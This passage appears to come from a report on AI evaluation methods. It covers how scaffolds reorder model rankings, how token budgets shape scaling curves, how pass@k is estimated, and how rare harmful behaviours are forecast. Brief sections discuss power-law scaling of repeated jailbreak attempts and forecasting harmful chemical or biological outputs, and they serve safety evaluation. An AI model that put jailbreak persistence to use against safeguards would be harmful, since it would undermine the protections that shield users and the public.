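More direct evidence comes from running the same models in several scaffolds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. These are their scores on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
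| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. The 8-point lead is only five tasks and could be chance. The 38-point change in the gap between scaffolds is almost certainly too large to be chance, since its standard deviation would be about 6 points if reruns varied as much as they did on the 45 hard coding tasks in the previous section.

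Spearman's ρ between pairs of scaffolds, which we calculated from the published scores, averages 0.86 on Terminal-Bench 4, 0.60 on ALE-CLI (professional workflows) and 0.48 on TUA-Bench (general terminal work). These figures are crude because, with only five models, swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9. Terminal-Bench 4 has the highest average despite Claude's large swing because Kimi and DeepSeek come fourth and fifth in every scaffold. On TUA-Bench the models' scores are closer together, and GLM falls from second in OpenHands to last in PI while Kimi rises from last to second.

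The top-ranked model changes less across scaffolds than the full ranking does. GPT comes first in 10 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, and Claude wins the other two, both in OpenHands. But the winner can also depend on whether the models are compared in the same scaffold or each in its best one. On TUA-Bench, GPT beats Claude in three of the four shared scaffolds, but Claude in Claude Code (69%) beats GPT in Codex (64%) and in every other scaffold Li and colleagues tested. A buyer who can choose any scaffold needs to compare each model's best system, while one committed to PI needs only the PI results.

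The trajectories suggest that some model-scaffold pairs work badly because each scaffold has a weakness that affects some models much more than others. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi was repeating an edit command that was missing a required part. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT set its own time limits on most commands and did well with PI.

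A model and scaffold that work well together on one benchmark may not do so on another. Of the five models, only Kimi did best in the same scaffold (openJiuwen) on all three benchmarks. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the order of the scaffolds varied between models and benchmarks, although OpenCode did best overall. A company therefore can't safely assume that the best model and the best scaffold from separate rankings will make the best system.

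*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It fitted scores from the public SWE-bench leaderboard as a model effect plus a scaffold effect, with no interaction, and got an R² of 0.989. If that formula were exactly right, every scaffold would rank the models in the same order. But the fit used 20 scores to estimate 16 quantities, so even random scores would give an average R² of about 0.79. The result is weak evidence that interactions are small on this leaderboard.

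### Small tests that appear to reorder models

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, compared three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test of customer service with a simulated customer. Each system tried the same 15 retail tasks once. The table shows how many it solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
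|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Sonnet is first or tied for first in all four scaffolds. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in one scaffold and comes last in another, which the paper presents as a change in ranking, but only Haiku and GPT-4o trade places, and they are never more than one task apart.

When the researchers reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, so a rerun can change a score by more than the gap between Haiku and GPT-4o. The researchers also found no statistically significant differences between scaffolds and offer the results only as estimates. The few-shot row needs extra caution because HAL's researchers found that this scaffold's worked examples overlapped with test tasks in τ-bench's airline section. This comparison used the retail section, where nobody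 has reported the same problem.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) has a larger sample but a similar problem. It tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about banking conduct rules. One Qwen model ranked first, with 93.6% correct, when the scaffold added a reviewer, and last, with 82.1%, when the model had to search for the bank's policy. This drop was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, and the test for whether scaffold effects differ between models gave a p-value of 0.07. The paper treats the changes in rank as a warning against relying on one scaffold, which seems about right.

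### When a ranking is likely to hold

A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing part of the task for them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where a model has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and the submitted data was identical and correct for all seven models. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still scored 100% on a task with duplicate records, GPT-4o scored 40% and the other two scored 0%. In Ndzomga's formula, the original scaffold has an α of zero, so its results can't predict how the models would rank in a scaffold that leaves more to them.

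In less extreme cases, the size of the gap between two models matters most. In the invented example, V(model × scaffold) was 0.5, so the difference between two models' scaffold effects has a variance of 1. Suppose that, across many scaffolds, one model solves a typical task 50% of the time and another solves it 73% of the time, a gap of 1 in log(p / (1 − p)). Even with unlimited tasks, the weaker model would come out ahead in about 16% of scaffolds. If the stronger model solved 62%, the order would reverse in about 31% of scaffolds, and if it solved 88%, in about 2%.

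The real variance is uncertain and differs between benchmarks, so these percentages are only rough. But most leaderboard readers choose between models near the top, where the gaps are small. They would do better to run the top few models in their own scaffold, and Ndzomga's results suggest that a well-chosen part of the test is often enough to rank them.

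## What happens when the model gets more tokens?

The token budget is easier to study than the scaffold, because one long run shows what would have happened with a smaller budget. If a model solves a task after 3 million tokens, it would have failed with a cap of 2 million and passed with a cap of 4 million. An evaluator can therefore set one large cap, record how many tokens each success took, and plot the success rate against tokens spent to get an inference scaling curve.

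### How to build the curve

McFadyen and colleagues give a precise definition. Let sᵢ be the final score of trajectory i (on most benchmarks, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure), and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. At budget t, the trajectory counts as:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all trajectories. Suppose a model makes five attempts, each capped at 10 million tokens, and three succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens. The curve rises from 0% to 20% at 400,000 tokens, to 40% at 3 million and to 60% at 8 million. Evaluators usually plot the budget on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps to the right multiply the budget by the same factor.

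This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller cap, but a model that is told its budget may work differently. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a stated budget of 5 million tokens to build a cheap program that could match the model's performance, and many ran out before they finished. An agent that manages its budget better would submit something earlier, so a curve taken from long runs may understate what it can do with fewer tokens.

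To see whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the second half of the budget:

slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points, and the slope is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 48% at 5 million tokens and 50% at 10 million, the slope is 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6. The researchers treat a slope below 1 as a plateau.

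On a small test, this slope depends heavily on luck. The study used 12 tasks from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with five trajectories per task in each feedback condition. A single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and raises the slope from zero to 5.5.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The main experiment covered six models, three from the Claude Opus family and three from the GPT-5 family, on five benchmarks. Earlier data from UK AISI on two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, the models could submit up to 999 answers per trajectory. After each failed answer, the scaffold prompted them to refine it or try something different. A separate model ended the trajectory if it judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

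The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the study's cap. The last column, which we calculated, divides each gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
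| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens raised Terminal-Bench scores only slightly, but the cap was just 1.4 times the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in tokens, the gain was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the starting budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests by 10 million.

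HealthBench scores plateaued more clearly, barely rising with a token budget 625 times larger. The FrontierMath average combines very different results across models. The two oldest, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts to find out what newer models do with the extra tokens. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two trajectories. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens a success takes. They regressed each on the model's release date and task difficulty, excluding the cybersecurity test that had only one task.

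Reach grew on all six remaining benchmarks. On tasks of average difficulty, the regressions put the newest model 63 percentage points above the oldest on FrontierMath but only 4 points above it on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved everywhere except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the short cybersecurity tasks, but efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

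An older model's plateau is therefore poor evidence about a newer model. Someone who saw GPT-5 level off on FrontierMath might have kept the token cap low for its successors and missed much of their improvement.

### Cybersecurity tests

Giving models more tokens or turns used to make little difference on cybersecurity tasks, because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. UK AISI ran its tasks with up to 50 million tokens, and the AI security company Irregular ran its tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

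Longer attack simulations gave a similar result. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. But in the later data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, two of five models levelled off on the larger network: the oldest, which probably couldn't get any further, and the newest, which had already completed most of the steps.

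Other studies show that gains can run out earlier. In a joint testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing on the Cybench tasks from a much larger token budget. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found plateaus among models from every release period it examined, though the largest useful budget grew over time. A log-linear rise therefore seems to hold over a limited range of token budgets that depends on the model and the tasks.

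### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend 10 million tokens on one trajectory (serial spending) or on ten trajectories of 1 million each (parallel spending). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's token cap, counting a task as solved if any trajectory solved it. Splitting the budget ten ways raised the average from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added 6 points on Terminal-Bench and about 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

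Some of the HealthBench gain is probably noise. A model graded the answers, mostly with scores between 0 and 1, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because some are too high and others too low. But they don't cancel when only the best of ten attempts counts, because the highest score is more likely to be one that the grader set too high.

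Splitting the budget also has a drawback, since each attempt starts from nothing. On the three benchmarks where models work with tools, splitting helped only near the cap. On FrontierMath, the three newest models all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether one long run is better than several shorter ones. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, compared with 36.1 for the best of six two-hour runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 100 million tokens per session and found that long sessions eventually lose their advantage.

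Liu and colleagues rated solutions with Elo, the system used in chess, because raw scores on different tasks aren't comparable. They compared agents with independent sampling, which gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Agents often improved faster than this at first, since they could build on earlier work, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly. They then used the point where the rates crossed to decide how to split 100 million tokens into sessions on a shape-packing problem. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, so they would produce the better solution about 82% and 89% of the time, respectively.

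The two results are compatible if two-hour runs are too short to make much progress and very long runs eventually stop improving. *EdgeBench* didn't test splits in between, such as two runs of six hours. Either way, a curve from single trajectories doesn't show the best result possible with a given budget.

### When the test causes the plateau

A flat curve can mean that the model has reached its limit, or that the test stopped it from using the tokens. When the models got no feedback on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the rule against repeated answers ended between 92% and 100% of trajectories. Most of these models never used the full budget, so the flat end of the curve doesn't show what they would have done if pushed to keep working. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, about a third of the trajectories without feedback ran out of tokens. Evaluators should report why failed attempts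 ended, because a larger budget can only directly help attempts that ran out of tokens.

Giving the model more tokens may not help much. When *Agent in a Bottle* let its agents continue past 5 million tokens, some improved substantially, but most still fell short for reasons other than the token limit.

Limited memory may also cause the curve to flatten. Liu and colleagues found that agents improved no faster than independent sampling after the scaffold had compressed their context a few times. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a 1-million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. A better way of storing old work might therefore raise a curve that looks flat.

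### Feedback that users may not have

Many of the gains depend on feedback about whether the model's answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points to the first-answer score when the scaffold provided this feedback and 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

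Even without feedback, the curve uses the best answer from each trajectory, while a user has to pick one. Scoring only the last answer lowered results on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they found it.

Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can run the code and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so both have something close to the evaluator's checker, but a patient who asks for medical advice doesn't. The curve with feedback is therefore more relevant to the programmer and the attacker than to the patient, for whom a curve based on the final answer is more relevant.

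### Longer tasks need more tokens

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for why many curves keep rising. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, found the cheapest successful run on each, and compared its cost with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

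If a task takes a person ten times as long, a model needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose token use grows in proportion to task length, and a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens. With a cap of 5 million, the model can finish a four-hour task but will fail an eight-hour one, even if it has all the skills it needs.

The token budget has a large effect on a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate. One recent model's 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects how fast time horizons appear to grow from one model to the next.

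The exponent may be somewhat too low, because tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed have no successful run and drop out of the data, and most of these tasks are long. UK AISI also roughly estimates that a minute of human work needs thousands of tokens, an hour needs millions and a week needs billions. These figures rise faster than they would with an exponent of 1.0, so they are useful only as a very loose guide.

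Other data also link human time to token use, but loosely enough that human time is a poor guide to the token budget for a single task, though a reasonable one for a whole test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles, with human time explaining about half of the variation in token use (on a log scale). It included only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on 500 software bugs with expert ratings of how long each would take to fix. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.32, and about 7% of the bugs rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated over an hour.

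### Extending a curve past the cap

Large budgets are already affordable. With a cap of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's cybersecurity runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the rate of the most expensive run, 800 million tokens would cost under $1,000. As tokens get cheaper, a cap that covers everything an attacker can afford today may not do so next year. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens in a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch. METR (2026) suggests treating ability as a curve of score against money spent, which allows people and models to be plotted on the same axis.

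To illustrate the danger of small budgets, UK AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose we want to know how it would do with 800 million. If success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget t:

success (%) = 30 + 17.9 × log₁₀(t / 50 million)

This gives 52%. But a logistic curve, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, fits the same two points just as well. With p as the chance of success:

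log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.85 + 1.50 × log₁₀(t / 50 million)

It gives 72%. Both curves assume that the model keeps improving. If 60% of the tasks are beyond it at any budget, we could instead use a logistic curve that levels off at 40%:

| Budget (tokens) | Straight line | Logistic | Logistic with a 40% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 18% | 13% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
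| 100 million | 35% | 40% | 34% |
| 800 million | 52% | 72% | 39% |

The curves nearly agree between the two tested budgets, but their estimates at 800 million tokens are 33 points apart. A third measurement at 10 million tokens might not be enough to tell the curves apart, because the gaps between them there are only 2 to 4 points. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, the standard error would be about 2 points even if all the attempts were independent.

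None of the three is right by default. The straight line gives impossible scores at both ends, falling below zero under about 1 million tokens and exceeding 100% above about 400 billion. The plain logistic makes the strong assumption that the model could solve every task on a hard test with enough tokens. The third needs a ceiling, and two points provide no evidence of where it is.

How average success rises with the token budget depends mostly on the tasks. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at tasks one at a time and found that each has a fairly narrow range of budgets (on a log scale) over which the model goes from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding. The average success rate at a given budget is therefore close to the share of tasks whose range lies below that budget. If the ranges are evenly spaced on the log scale, the average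 rises in a straight line, and if few tasks remain beyond the token cap, it flattens. An evaluator who stops at 50 million tokens can't see how many more tasks the model would solve at 200 million, though estimates of how long the tasks take humans may give some idea.

### Forecasts from cheap runs

Long runs are expensive, so a reliable way to predict their results from short ones would be useful. UK AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods. Published results so far are mixed.

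The best forecasts come from *EdgeBench*, which followed five models on 134 tasks. Its researchers fitted the average score with an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)ᵝ)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. This is the logistic curve with a ceiling from the table above, except that time replaces tokens and the ceiling is estimated from the data. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below 1 point for every model.

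That forecast is accurate, but it was fairly easy to make. It less than doubled the time, whereas going from 50 to 800 million tokens is a 16-fold increase. Opus 4.8 improved only from 48.1 to 51.3 between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 3 points. The curve did beat a straight line in log time. A line through Opus's scores at 2 and 6 hours gives 53.8 at 12 hours, which is 2.5 points too high. The models also got unusually rich feedback, and the fit became steadily worse as the average covered fewer tasks.

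Forecasts for single runs have been poor. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether two language models and a specialised forecasting network could use the first 5% to 20% of a research agent's run to predict how its best score would develop. None did better than assuming the score would stay the same. Progress came in steps with long flat stretches between them, and the language models kept predicting gains that did not happen. Looking at several runs of the same task was more successful, but as a way to rank tasks by how much room for improvement they had left.

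Researchers can also use a statistical model to try to separate wrong attempts from unfinished ones. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) did this for reasoning questions with short token limits. At 128 tokens, a method that ignored the limit predicted 16% accuracy, the paper's method predicted 1.1%, and the actual accuracy was 0.14%. Allowing for unfinished answers removed most of the error, but the prediction was still about eight times the actual accuracy.

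Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation needs five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most for judging whether a model has gained a dangerous ability.

For now, short runs are more useful for telling which model is ahead than for predicting how far it will get. Evaluators who want to extend a curve can at least test their method on existing data by fitting it to the first few million tokens of each trajectory and checking its forecast against the rest. Some long runs will still be necessary, and they leave less money for repeats. UK AISI describes one way to save money, which is to repeat each task only until the estimate of its result is precise enough.

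## What do sampling settings and repeated attempts change?

Most published scores show how often a model succeeds in one attempt, but many users can let the model try several times. How much they gain depends on whether they can recognise a right answer, and on whether the model fails the same tasks every time or different ones.

### Any success, every success or one chosen answer

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding at a task, and its attempts are independent. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is then:

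pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from n runs with c successes. Simply using c/n for p gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator in 2021 for tests of code writing:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

The term choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k runs that contain no success. The chance that any given group contains no success is (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction therefore equals (1 − p)ᵏ on average, which makes the estimator unbiased. With one success in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, because half of all groups of five include the successful run. Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 41%. The formula only works if n is at least k.

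The chance that all k attempts succeed, often written pass^k, is pᵏ, and its estimator is choose(c, k) / choose(n, k). It can be far lower than the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a Qwen model fine-tuned for coding, succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. On average, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the bugs, and all five succeeded on 15.5%.

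A programmer with thorough tests can keep trying until the code passes, so their success rate is close to pass@k. A user who can't check answers and takes the first one gets pass@1, even if the budget allows more attempts. Pass^k matters to a company whose agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

Users who can't check answers can still use a rule to choose among them. The accuracy of the chosen answer is a separate measure from single-attempt accuracy and pass@k. Majority voting works if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones. With enough samples, the vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the vote will almost always pick that answer, even though pass@k approaches 100%.

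An unreliable checker also limits the gain from more attempts. If 1% of a model's answers are right and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, the first accepted answer is right only about a third of the time. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but the chance that the accepted answer is right stays at about a third.

With enough attempts, a model can get a benchmark question right by guessing. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) drew 1,024 samples per problem. When 32 or fewer were correct, it used GPT-5 to check their reasoning and discarded correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

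### The average doesn't determine pass@k

Two models with the same average score of 10% can have different pass@10 scores. A model with a 10% chance of success on every task has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, while a model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@10 of 10%.

Real models fall in between. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of fixing every bug, its pass@5 would be 88% rather than 52.9%, and it would fix 0.5% of bugs on all five attempts rather than 15.5%.

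METR describes a similar mixture for GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, the average success rate is 50% and pass@10 is 67%, compared with 99.9% if every task had a 50% chance. A 50% time horizon therefore doesn't mean a user can get nearly any two-hour task done by trying a few more times.

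METR runs each task only six times, however, and a model with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all six runs 53% of the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed in all six runs may therefore be ones it solves rarely. With hundreds or thousands of attempts, rarely solved tasks largely determine how pass@k grows.

### Why repeated sampling can follow a power law

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts at mathematics and coding problems. They found that the average success rate often followed a power law in the number of attempts:

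−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of tasks still unsolved. With b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts would halve that share.

This is odd, because on a single task with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower fall of the average to the very hard tasks. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the tasks where p is well above 1/k but not those where it is well below, so the share still unsolved depends on how many tasks have p below about 1/k.

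Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates near zero is about A × pᵇ⁻¹, then for large k:

−log(pass@k) ≈ A × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ

Here A is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, so A × Γ(b) doesn't change with k. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If every task had a 50% success rate, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after 10 attempts and practically none after 100.

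The success rate of repeated attempts to jailbreak a model (get it to answer a request it should refuse) often follows a power law too, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster than any power law. The explanation also covers this exception, because every harmful prompt in the test worked on that model within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no tail of very hard prompts to slow the rise.

### Estimating the tail from few runs

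The simplest way to predict pass@k for large k is to fit the power law to small values of k and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works badly because the fitted points all come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated, and because the power law may hold only at values of k larger than those measured. Some of the extended fits predicted success rates above 100%.

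Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely, then calculate:

predicted pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function. They also spend more of their runs on the hardest tasks, because at large k it makes almost no difference whether the model solves an easy task 25% or 75% of the time. They tested the method on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data with 10,000 attempts per task, and its predictions for k up to 1,000 were closer to the true values than those of earlier methods.

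The method still relies on the assumed shape of the distribution, which the runs may not be able to confirm. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the success counts from n runs per task determine pass@k up to k = n, but generally not for larger k, however many tasks the test has. For example, with one run per task, the two models with 10% averages would both score about 10%, even if the test had a million more tasks.

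To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh took the 10,000 attempts per task that Brown and colleagues had published for two Llama 3 models. They calculated the range of failure rates at k = 1,000 that would be consistent with 16 or 64 runs per task:

| Model and test | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs | Rate in the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
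| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K (school maths) | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

For the larger model on MATH, 16 runs leave the failure rate uncertain by a factor of about 2,600. The 64-run ranges are narrow, but they assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Each of these tests has fewer than 150 tasks, so a real evaluation would leave much more uncertainty.

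On GSM8K, the beta method's predicted failure rate was about 200 times too low, even with 64 runs per task. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one task that the model solved 13 times in 10,000, while it solved every other task more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the easy tasks assigns almost no probability to such an outlier. On the other three datasets, the predicted failure rate was 6% to 43% too high.

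### From thousands of queries to millions

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it will ever do something dangerous when millions of people use it. Predicting this is harder than predicting pass@k, because real use brings new queries as well as more attempts. If a model behaves well on a million test queries, its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion real queries.

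In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability p that each test query makes the model misbehave, rather than recording only whether it did. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small p. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to estimate how high p will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

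They turn each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, log S is close to a straight line at the high end:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. About one query in n exceeds the score where S = 1/n, so the forecast for n queries is:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5. The forecast p is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

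To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores. The forecast underestimated the true probability 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

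Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but isn't quite what a developer cares about. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but sampling a few hundred answers can't detect very small probabilities, which leaves less room for huge errors.

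The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that this could fail if attackers adapt to the model or people put it to new uses. They forecast at most about three orders of magnitude ahead, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require forecasting six.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even without a change in distribution. It divides the forecast's error into noise from the few queries used in the fit, which tends to make the forecast too high, and errors that depend on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if the line bends upwards beyond the test data, or if the test misses a rare but risky kind of query. For example, a million test queries will probably miss a kind that makes up one in 100 million, but ten billion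 real queries will include about 100 of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though they had split the prompts at random into test and deployment sets. They propose fine-tuning models to make the forecast more accurate, which worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

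*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts, but for an easier problem. It used 30% of a set of harmful queries to predict the risk in the other 70%. The set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so a random split would put paraphrases of nearly every query in both parts.

These forecasts are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If the trend points to a serious failure within the expected number of queries, the developer has a good reason to act. A forecast of low risk is much weaker evidence, because the test may have missed the kind of query that causes the worst failures.

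### Temperature, seeds and prompt format

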